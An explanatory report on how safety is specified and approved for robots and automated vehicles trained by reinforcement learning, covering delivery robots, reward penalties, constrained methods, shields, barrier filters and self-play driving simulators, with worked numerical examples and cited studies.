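# Safety requirements for robots and vehicles that learn by interaction: government policy, technical standards and reinforcement learning practice

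## What learning by interaction, safety requirements and approval mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains machines by trial and error. The machine takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it expects. Engineers use RL, mostly in simulation, to teach robots and automated vehicles how to move among people. The laws and technical standards for these machines were developed for products whose behaviour the maker fixes before inspection. For a machine that learns, a regulator has to decide what may change after approval, who must show that the change is safe, and what evidence is sufficient.

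Delivery robots are a good first example because they are slow, fairly simple and already in use on pavements in the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Germany, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. They can still cause damage at low speed. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports that in one week of 2026, a robot from the Californian operator Coco Robotics, whose robots can only go about 5 mph (2.2 metres per second), shattered one shelter and a Serve Robotics machine shattered another. In the example used here, a delivery robot has to travel from one end of a stretch of pavement to the other while a pedestrian walks towards it.

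### How the robot learns

In RL, the state is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment, including the position and speed of the robot and of the pedestrian. A real robot gets only an imperfect reading of the state through its sensors. An action is what the robot does next, such as speeding up, braking or steering. The policy is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training consists of changing the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output.

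Siebinga and Abbink (2025), in *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, trained almost exactly this robot on a simulated sidewalk 15 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. The robot received small rewards for progress and small penalties for straying from the desired speed and heading or for abrupt control. It received a large reward for reaching the far end and a large penalty for colliding or leaving the sidewalk. Nobody told it which side to pass on. It made 12,000 attempts, or episodes. The first thousand were on an empty sidewalk, the next thousand included a pedestrian standing still, and the rest included a simulated walker who reacted to the robot.

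The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected discounted return. In the notation of *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) it is

$$J_{\pi}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi$ for the policy they produce and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything that might happen when the robot follows that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Siebinga and Abbink set it at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now.

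The average in that formula matters a good deal for safety because frequent rewards can outweigh rare collisions. In an invented example, arrival earns 10 points and a collision costs 100. A robot that squeezes past pedestrians and hits one in a hundred can expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 points. A robot that waits hits nobody but arrives 50 steps later, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step it can expect 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6. Training will therefore favour squeezing past. Raising the penalty to 400 reverses the ranking, but a manoeuvre that hits one person in a thousand would then score 9.6 and still beat waiting. Because a penalty does not limit how often collisions happen, some researchers prefer constrained methods that cap an expected cost separately.

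The robot also has to explore, because it cannot find out that passing early on the left works well unless it sometimes tries it. Siebinga and Abbink's network produced an average and a spread for acceleration and steering. The robot chose its actions at random from that range during training and used the average during evaluation. A bad random action does no harm in a simulator, but on a street it could injure someone standing next to the robot.

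The trained robot never hit the simulated pedestrian in 200 test encounters, and neither did a second, more cautious version. But both swerved for no evident reason before they came near the pedestrian, and both tended to speed up towards the far end to get the reward sooner. Siebinga and Abbink caution that nobody had yet validated their model pedestrian against real ones, that the robot's sensors were perfect, and that it met only one person at a time. The sample is also small, so even in the simulator, no collisions in 200 independent trials is compatible with a true collision rate as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

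### When the learning happens

"The robot learns" can describe three quite different arrangements, and companies' own accounts do not always make clear which one they mean.

In the simplest arrangement, engineers train the policy in simulation, stop training, and install a frozen model, whose parameters do not change while the product is in use. A frozen model can still behave unpredictably because it receives new inputs on the street. Fortune (2025) reported that a co-founder of Serve Robotics told a conference how one of the company's robots stopped in Los Angeles in front of a pet baby goat, which its training data had not prepared it for. A robot with a frozen model does not learn from such an encounter, so it will have the same trouble the next time.

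The usual remedy is release-cycle retraining, in which the fleet records what it encounters, engineers retrain the model away from the product, and the company releases a new frozen model. *Robotics and Edge AI*, a promotional page from the supplier NVIDIA, reports that Serve's fleet logs about a million miles of data a month to "continuously improve" the robots' learning. A fleet can collect data on the street while its model stays the same between releases, so "continuously" doesn't necessarily mean that the robots change as they drive.

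With in-service learning, the deployed robot changes its own parameters during use. *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* (Zhou, 2025) comes close to describing this. Zhou is chief AI scientist at Coco, which refines its models by RL in simulation and is developing algorithms that learn from the moments when a remote human operator takes over. He describes robots "adapting in real time" and cites his own research on learning a policy during such interventions. But he also describes a loop between deployment, data collection and model improvement, which would fit release-cycle retraining equally well. The two differ in whether a deployed robot's parameters can change before anyone has checked the new ones.

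### From a hazard to a requirement

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in the setting where it is used. To achieve this, engineers look for hazards, the situations that could lead to harm, and write safety requirements to address them. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do.

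Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one way of finding hazards. Nancy Leveson developed it for accidents that happen even though every component works. As described in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), analysts define the boundary of the system, including its human operators, identify control actions that would be unsafe, trace their causes, and derive testable requirements. For the delivery robot, "keep going" is unsafe when somebody is in the way, but "stop" can also be unsafe. John Roberts, a Chicago resident who has petitioned to suspend the robots, told MyJoyOnline of reports that they had blocked emergency vehicles by behaving erratically at crosswalks. The robotaxi company Waymo follows the same order, from hazard to mitigation to requirement to verification, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

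"Do not hit people" is a good aim but doesn't work as a requirement, because a robot could meet it by never leaving the depot. It also doesn't specify what counts as hitting. Roberts also says he saw a report of somebody struck by a robot's safety flag. Nobody reading the requirement could tell who counts as a person, either. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on pedestrian crossings, repeats an example in which detection software ignored a skateboarder because its training data included only people moving at walking pace.

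The distance at which the robot must detect a person depends heavily on how fast that person is approaching. A robot travelling at 2.2 metres per second needs about 1.6 seconds and 2.3 metres to stop, assuming it takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers about 2.2 metres in that time, so the robot must detect them from about 4.5 metres away. A skateboarder at 5 metres per second covers about 8 metres, so the robot must detect them from more than 10 metres away. "Do not hit people" might therefore become "on dry, level paving in daylight, the robot shall detect any person approaching at up to 5 metres per second from at least 11 metres away, and shall be stationary before that person reaches it". A tester can try to make the robot fail this requirement, but an engineer would still have to add how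 often it may fail and a matching requirement against needless stops.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a complete chain of this sort for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that exists only in simulation. It identifies two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake unnecessarily, which can kill too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The system requirement covers both hazards by stating that the car must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers then derived requirements for the component that recognises pedestrians. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, the component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy, miss no more than 7 per cent of them within 50 metres, and place them within 50 centimetres of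 their true position.

The SMIRK team took the 93 per cent figure from a worked example in somebody else's guidance and then checked it by experiment. They did not derive it from how many deaths society would tolerate. It is also unclear how a 7 per cent miss rate adds up over a whole approach. The camera takes many images of the same pedestrian, but software that misses a person in one image may well miss them in the next for the same reason. The National Academies committee points out that established software methods allow critical subsystems with failure rates below $10^{-9}$, and doubts that statistical learning alone can close a gap of that size.

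*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) outlines a safety case for an imaginary robot in a nuclear storage pond. The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe. The parts beneath it cover the choice of design, the hazards (including collision), the requirements derived from those hazards, and the proof that the design meets them.

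Such an argument depends heavily on the stated environment. For automated vehicles, engineers call this the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. SMIRK's ODD covers only rural single-lane roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, moving at under 15 km/h. The developers deliberately kept it that small so that they could finish the argument, but a delivery company has less freedom to choose its pavements.

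Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, though they expect the parts on requirements and data to help with RL too. Developers can test a pedestrian detector on the same labelled images after every update. Testing an RL policy is harder because the policy partly determines which situations the robot meets, so situations recorded under last month's policy may leave out some that arise under this month's.

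### Laws, standards and approval

A law binds everyone it covers. Toronto has prohibited delivery robots from its sidewalks since 2021, and a safety case does not exempt an operator. A technical standard is a document that experts agree on through a standards body. It is voluntary by itself, but contracts and regulators may require it. One example is *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a final draft that will replace a 2014 edition. The earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for robots in road traffic, so a company whose robot also crosses streets would need something else for that part of the trip.

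Under European Union law, a standard gains a further effect once the EU's Official Journal cites it as harmonised. If a manufacturer follows the standard, authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). The standard remains voluntary, but a manufacturer who does not follow it has to prove compliance some other way. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a standard has been cited this way. ISS, Serbia's standards body, lists the service-robot draft next to EU machinery law and warns that a standard without the label "harmonized" has no such citation.

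Approval regimes differ in who acts first. Under type approval, used for cars in Europe, an authority examines a type of product before sale and permits every unit that conforms to it. Under self-certification, used for cars in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies, and the authority tests, investigates and orders recalls afterwards. The United Nations rules for automated driving have to work for countries that use either system. Delivery robots often reach the street by a less formal route. Chicago allows them under a pilot programme that ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. In Glendale, California, the councillor Ardy Kassakhian complained to MyJoyOnline that "no one asked us for permission".

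### What an approval covers

Under either regime, a robot is tested with particular parameters and therefore a particular behaviour. Approval applies to the behaviour that was examined, but further learning changes the parameters in order to replace that behaviour. Every regime for learning machines faces this difficulty.

Manufacturers have always modified products after approval. With ordinary software, an engineer can often point to the part that changed and argue that the rest still works as before. Engineers can't do this with a neural network, because one round of training can change all its parameters at once, and the National Academies committee notes that nobody can reliably find errors by inspecting the inside of a large network. In Siebinga and Abbink's work with two simulated robots, a small change in training had a large effect. The robots had the same design, training method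 and reward, except that the cautious one also received a small penalty when the simulated pedestrian perceived a risk. Their paths differed only slightly, yet the pedestrian who met the cautious robot hardly had to steer or sidestep. The researchers knew the change was an improvement only because they ran the tests again.

For a frozen model, the original test evidence holds as long as the street resembles the test conditions. A model retrained for each release can be tested before it goes out, and the argument is over how many tests to repeat. In-service learning changes the model without that chance to test it first. If a hundred robots each learn on their own street, they may soon have a hundred different policies, none of them the one on file. If they learn by RL, they will also try out actions among passers-by.

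Forbidding all changes after approval would not ensure safety, because it would also preserve known faults. After the Chicago crash, Serve said it was reviewing the incident "to make improvements". If an improvement involves retraining the policy, whoever allowed the robot onto the pavement has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

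## How reinforcement learning methods express safety

How engineers build safety into a learning robot partly determines how much earlier evidence still applies after retraining. They can discourage unsafe behaviour in the training objective, through a penalty, a constraint or a measure of risk, or they can add a separate component that replaces the policy's unsafe actions before they reach the motors. Only the separate component can protect people during the robot's first attempts, and only if its model of what is dangerous is correct.

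### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens:

$$r'_t = r_t - P\,c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the robot collides at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the size of the penalty. Any RL algorithm can train on the new reward without modification.

Suppose a reward function deducts 100 points for a collision and gives 1 point for a shortcut with a 0.5 per cent risk of collision. The expected gain from the shortcut is 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 points, so training favours taking it. A fleet that took it 1,000 times a day would average five collisions a day, yet its score would still rise by an average of 500 points. With this penalty, training favours every one-point shortcut with a collision risk below 1 per cent. To rule out one-point shortcuts with risks down to one in a million, engineers would have to set the penalty at a million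 points.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined nine published reward functions for automated driving and found that researchers had often set the penalty for crashing far too low. In seven of the nine, a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination scores higher than staying parked. None required fewer collisions per kilometre than the team's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The functions came from research projects, one of them on a racing game, so they are weak evidence of what companies use. All eight research groups that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they liked the resulting behaviour.

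If the penalty for collisions is very large, the robot may learn that it is best not to move, because it collides often early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The largest usable penalty varies from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed cost weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest weight that preserved at least 75 per cent of the unpenalised return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

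The only guarantee is that if training finds the best policy, that policy will have the highest expected score for the chosen weighting of collisions against task performance. Nothing limits the number of collisions during training or afterwards.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model behind RL. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a separate cost for each step and a budget $d$ for the total. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the problem as

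$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward of an episode and $J_C$ its expected total cost. Many algorithms solve this through its Lagrangian, which folds the constraint back into a single objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that the algorithm, rather than the engineer, sets. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a typical rule. After each measurement, the algorithm adds a small multiple of the measured cost minus the budget to $\lambda$, then keeps the result between zero and a maximum.

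Suppose the robot in the shortcut example meets one shortcut per trip, each collision has a cost of 1, and the budget is one collision per 1,000 trips. Taking the shortcut every time has an expected cost of 0.005 per trip, five times the budget, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 200, the expected penalty exceeds the one point gained and the robot stops taking the shortcut. The cost then falls below the budget, $\lambda$ declines, and eventually the robot starts taking the shortcut again. The exact solution is to take the shortcut at random on one trip in five, which uses the whole budget. The constraint therefore caps the average number of collisions but gives the robot no incentive to stay below the cap.

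This kind of swing also happens in practice. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes costs and multipliers that oscillated throughout training, with policies that often broke the constraint. To damp the swings, it adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard feedback device in engineering. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller, tested only in simulation. Better cost measurements alone would not solve the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the exactly optimal multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the average cost crosses the budget, even when the algorithm knows that cost perfectly.

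Theory does offer a guarantee for the final policy. Liu (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proves that an algorithm can return a nearly optimal policy whose constraint violation is at most $\varepsilon$, with a probability as high as one likes, after roughly $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, even a crude model of a pavement with 10,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps would need on the order of $10^{11}$ episodes for an $\varepsilon$ of 1, compared with the 12,000 for which Siebinga and Abbink's robot trained.

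Engineers therefore use neural networks, which generalise between similar states, and give up the proof. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the Lagrangian method then does not guarantee even the average. The Lagrangian algorithm in *Learning When to Act* had a budget of 0.01, but its hard-violation rate was 7.95 per cent on a simulated pendulum and 35.40 per cent on a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). Both rates rose with further training. The final pendulum models averaged 43 per cent, and the spread between training runs was larger than that average.

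### Limits on the worst cases

An expected-cost budget can also treat very different policies as equal. Suppose the budget is 1. One delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 in every episode because it always passes somebody too closely, though it injures nobody. Another incurs a cost of 100 in 1 per cent of episodes, when it knocks somebody down, and no cost in the rest. Both average 1, so both comply and neither would cause $\lambda$ to change.

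Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates the two. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

$F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes do not exceed. Over the worst 10 per cent of episodes, the close passer's average cost is 1 and the other robot's is 10. Over the worst 1 per cent, the averages are 1 and 100. If the engineers replace the expected cost in the CMDP with CVaR and keep the limit at 1, only the close passer complies.

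Another option is to limit the probability that the cost exceeds the budget, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does. But if the limit were 1 per cent of episodes, the robot that knocks people down would meet it, even if the rare cost were 10,000 instead of 100.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost of the worst episodes under five standard algorithms that constrain expected cost. They used navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated tests, and ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes of up to 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 25. On the easiest task, three algorithms earned similar, high rewards but had average costs of 47 to 52, about twice the budget. Only constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts how far each update can move the policy, kept its average cost within the budget. However, it earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with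 about 25 for the three best, and its worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of 139. Across the three tasks, every algorithm's worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, though each figure comes from only one to four training runs.

Stricter methods did not bring tail cost within budget in the cluttered navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of them over 38 further training runs, including some aimed directly at CVaR. As the weight on cost rose, the reward fell towards zero, but tail cost stayed several times over budget. On simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit, several methods, including ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower internal budget, brought tail cost within budget and kept a good reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are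 both safe and successful, which was rarely possible in the navigation tasks. If they are right, a regulator who sets a stricter limit may in some settings make robots less useful without making them safe.

If a robot injures someone in 1 per cent of trips, a test of 100 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of including no injuries. The robot that knocks people down would then show a cost of zero and look better than the robot that passes close to them. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that rare events also leave little training data for learning the cost of some actions. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to much worse ones. This helps if the worst accidents follow the same pattern as the lesser ones. A collision may well be a near miss that went slightly further, but a brake failure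 would not fit the pattern.

If training achieves a CVaR limit and the estimate is accurate, the average of the worst episodes stays within budget, though individual episodes may exceed it. Like the CMDP constraint, the limit applies to the trained policy, not to the episodes run during training.

### Shields

A shield removes unsafe actions from the robot's choices. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the origin of the method, engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen before, after or always. They also supply a simplified model of the environment. A program then works out which actions the robot may take in each state. Where outcomes are uncertain, the permitted set is

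$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\,a : \Pr(\text{violation} \mid s, a) \le \delta\,\}$$

with $\delta$ as the tolerated risk. The robot learns in the ordinary way, but only from actions in this set.

A shield does not depend on how the policy works, so its guarantee holds from the first step of training and after every later change to the policy. The guarantee does depend on the model correctly identifying dangerous actions. The choice of $\delta$ also matters, because small risks accumulate. A robot that makes 1,000 decisions per trip, each with an independent 0.001 risk of violating the requirement, would violate it on about 63 per cent of trips.

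*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in a small grid world where the learner can slip into lava, using thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and averaging five training runs for each. Shielded learners had only a few violations and reached a high reward early. Unshielded learners reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

A program can calculate the risk of every action in every square of a grid, but it cannot do this for a real pavement. *ProSh* (2025) therefore replaces the model with a learned estimate of risk. Its guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy, which is likely to be lowest early in training, when the robot explores most. The theoretical results also concentrate on environments where the same action always has the same effect, whereas pedestrians can respond differently to the same action.

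### Control barrier functions

For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The rule is

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\kappa\,h(x)$$

where $u$ is the action, $\dot{h}$ is how fast $h$ changes under that action, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The nearer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the edge it may not approach at all. A robot that starts in the safe region and always obeys the rule never leaves, a property called forward invariance.

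For the delivery robot, let $h$ be the distance to a pedestrian minus a margin of half a metre, and let $\kappa$ be 1 per second. If the pedestrian stands still, the robot's speed towards them in metres per second may not exceed $h$ in metres. Three metres from the margin, the robot can drive at its full speed of 2.2 metres per second, but one metre from the margin it must slow to 1 metre per second. If the pedestrian is walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the sum of the two speeds may not exceed $h$. One metre from the margin, the robot must then reverse at 0.4 metres per second or faster, and if a wall behind it prevents this, it has no permitted action.

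In use, a filter takes the policy's proposed action and finds the closest one that obeys the rule. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, write this as

$$u^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\,\|u - u^{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\kappa\,h(x)$$

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes adding a slack variable for cases where no safe action exists. This lets the filter violate the safety constraint by as little as possible, so the robot can still act, but the safety guarantee no longer applies.

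*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compared penalties, CMDP methods and barrier filters on two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre while following a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side. In the other, a quadrotor had to fly a loop whose top was above a 3-metre ceiling. Following either path exactly would therefore have broken a safety limit. The team trained each method ten times and tested every policy on 1,000 episodes. They also tested their own method, PS2-RL, which permits an action only if a learned backup policy could still bring the machine to a small region where a controller is proven to keep it safe.

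| Method | Lane keeping: safe episodes | Lane keeping: typical sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian CMDP | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
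| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The CMDP methods did badly partly because they target an average, while the test counted every violation. More surprisingly, the high penalty was almost as safe as the barrier filter and followed the path more closely. Measured safety alone therefore gives little reason to choose the filter. Its advantage is a proof that covers every starting state in its region, including untested ones. But the proof assumes that the engineers know exactly how the machine responds to each action, as they do in a simulator.

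In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints, using a policy already trained with a safe RL method. They ran the policy with and without the filter for about a minute each. In simulation, the policy broke its limits 3.14 times per second without the filter and never with it. On the real robot, the filter reduced violations from 10.04 per second to 0.80. The manufacturer's model misstated the robot's mass by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of its weight, and the team could correct this only approximately. Their analysis shows that when the model's error is bounded, the robot is guaranteed to stay near the safe region, but not strictly inside it. In simulated tests on uneven ground, the filter sometimes found no action that satisfied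 all its limits, and then even this weaker guarantee no longer held.

### Safe exploration and later changes

Safe exploration is researchers' term for learning that avoids harm during trial and error. It matters most for robots that learn while in service. Of the methods in this section, only shields and barrier filters offer any guarantee from the start of learning.

A filter also changes what the robot learns. Yang and colleagues trained policies to cross a simulated area with obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8 per cent of layouts while the filter was on. When the team removed the filter, success fell to 38.7 per cent, below the 51.4 per cent achieved by a policy trained with no filter or safety reward. The policy apparently depended on the corrections. When the training also penalised actions that needed correcting, success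 without the filter was 92.7 per cent. Yun and colleagues saw a larger drop on the quadrotor task, where removing the safety layer after training reduced the share of safe episodes from 100 per cent to zero.

If the company could later remove or loosen the filter, an approval would therefore have to cover the policy and the filter together. Replacing the policy while keeping the filter is more promising, because the proof applies to any policy behind the filter. The use of certified run-time monitors in aviation is based on similar reasoning. With penalties, CMDPs and CVaR, the evidence comes from measuring one particular policy, so a company that retrains has to measure again. Some retesting would still be sensible behind an unchanged filter, because the new policy might lead the robot more often into places where no safe action exists, or might do its job so badly that the robot blocks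 the pavement.

### Hazards that the formulas leave out

All these methods depend on the robot's information about the world, which may be wrong. A barrier filter calculates $h$ from an estimated distance. If the camera misses a pedestrian, $h$ does not account for them, and the robot can obey the rule and still hit them. If the estimated distance is half a metre too long, the error uses up the entire margin in the example above.

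Yang and colleagues consider noisy estimates a serious obstacle to using filters on real robots. They deployed their Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter and relied on what the policy had learned from the filter in training. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera, treated them as cylinders, and steered around them even when commanded to move straight toward them. The team demonstrated this behavior but did not measure a collision rate. They leave barriers that account for perception to future work.

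The cost itself may also be wrong. The Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks count violations at each time step, so a long, harmless scrape adds more cost than a short, violent impact. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that many driving rewards score a near miss the same as a wide, careful pass. It also finds that the main automotive safety standards address hazards and their severity but do not define safety in a way that an engineer could turn into a reward. If nobody writes a cost for blocking a wheelchair ramp or delaying an ambulance, training does not penalize those events.

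A robot can satisfy every safety constraint and still be dangerous. Muraccioli and colleagues commanded their simulated humanoid to walk fast and set the simulator to stop a run when the robot clearly broke a safety limit. Without the safety filter, every run ended because the robot exceeded a joint limit or its limbs collided with each other. The filter prevented all these violations, but the robot fell over in every run, typically after about three seconds. The constraints protected the robot's joints and motors, and none of them covered the safety of people nearby.

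Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, warn that leaving the definition of safety to developers alone could produce systems that are not safe for everyone. They quote a US National Institute of Standards and Technology definition that covers danger to life, health, property and the environment. For their example of a robot among pedestrians, they narrow it to limiting the chance of a physical collision, arguing that focusing on one application lets them take the discussion further. Developers make similar choices when they decide which events count as a cost and set the values of $d$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$. A regulator who receives only the violation rate cannot tell which hazards the developers left out.

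## How learning cars and robots are trained and updated today

Companies that use RL in cars and robots mostly finish the learning before a new version goes into service. Waymo trains its robotaxi software partly by RL in simulation. NVIDIA uses RL to refine driving models, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence uses it to make robot arms faster and more reliable at jobs such as folding laundry. The companies' accounts suggest that they retrain these systems between releases, and none describes a product that changes its own parameters during use. The practical problem is therefore deciding how much of the safety evidence for an old version still applies to the new one.

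### Self-play in simulated traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple trained a neural network to drive without using any recordings of human driving. The simulator, GigaFlow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The same network controls every road user, from lorries to pedestrians, so it learns by dealing with copies of itself, a method called self-play.

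Each copy gets a destination on one of eight maps, which the simulator randomly stretches and flips. The network receives an imperfect reading of its own state, the road and nearby traffic, and chooses an action. The reward favours reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalises running red lights or stop signs and accelerating harshly. After each batch of driving, the training algorithm adjusts the network and the copies drive again. Most driving is uneventful, so the algorithm discards up to 80 per cent of the experience and keeps the moments that turned out better or worse than predicted.

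The weights on these rewards vary at random between copies, and each copy receives its own weights as an input. Some copies drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. A cautious copy has to cope with all of them, because it cannot see the other copies' weights. Engineers can later change the reward weights to get another driving style without retraining. This complicates approval, because editing one input can make the same frozen model more likely to run a red light, and a rule that covered only changes to parameters would not apply to that edit.

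A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and costs under $8,000 at the team's price of less than $5 per million kilometres. The trained driver averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. For comparison, the team cites about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

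That comparison favours the software because, for the long test, the team reduced the random disturbances and set every road user's weights to prioritise safety. The driver therefore shared the road only with careful copies of itself. In one set of tests based on recorded traffic, the driver had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, or one in 236. After reviewing them, the team judged that the driver could have avoided only five, or one in about 8,800 scenarios. In the rest, either a simulated car did something the driver could not avoid, such as swerving into it, or the scenario began with the driver already in collision, typically with a pedestrian. The explanation is plausible, but the developers were judging their own software.

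### From the simulator to the street

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads. Their network received the positions of other road users directly, whereas a car has to work them out from its sensors. The random disturbances they added in training are one standard way to prepare a policy for the real world, since a policy that works across many slightly inaccurate simulators is more likely to work there too.

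Later experiments suggest that unfamiliar drivers are a larger obstacle than a lack of practice. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained drivers by self-play for 100 billion steps, then tested them both among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by a simple car-following formula. Further training did not close the gap between the two at-fault collision rates. According to the paper, GigaFlow's randomised weights are an effective remedy because they make the copies less alike. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a reward-maximising policy may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

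Training on a wider variety of roads also reduces collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), driving systems trained on 10 maps without human data had at-fault collisions in 42.8 per cent of tests in traffic controlled by a formula. With 10,000 maps the rate fell to 3.2 per cent, and 50,000 maps brought no further improvement (3.8 per cent). Adding 30 minutes of human driving to training on 100 maps cut the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8 per cent.

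*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GigaFlow's results by a group that hopes to deploy a car in Tartu, Estonia. The group used different software and made some major changes to the training, and its models did not reach the original performance. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to simulated camera images, which GigaFlow did not use, but replaces RL with a form of imitation that needs less experience.

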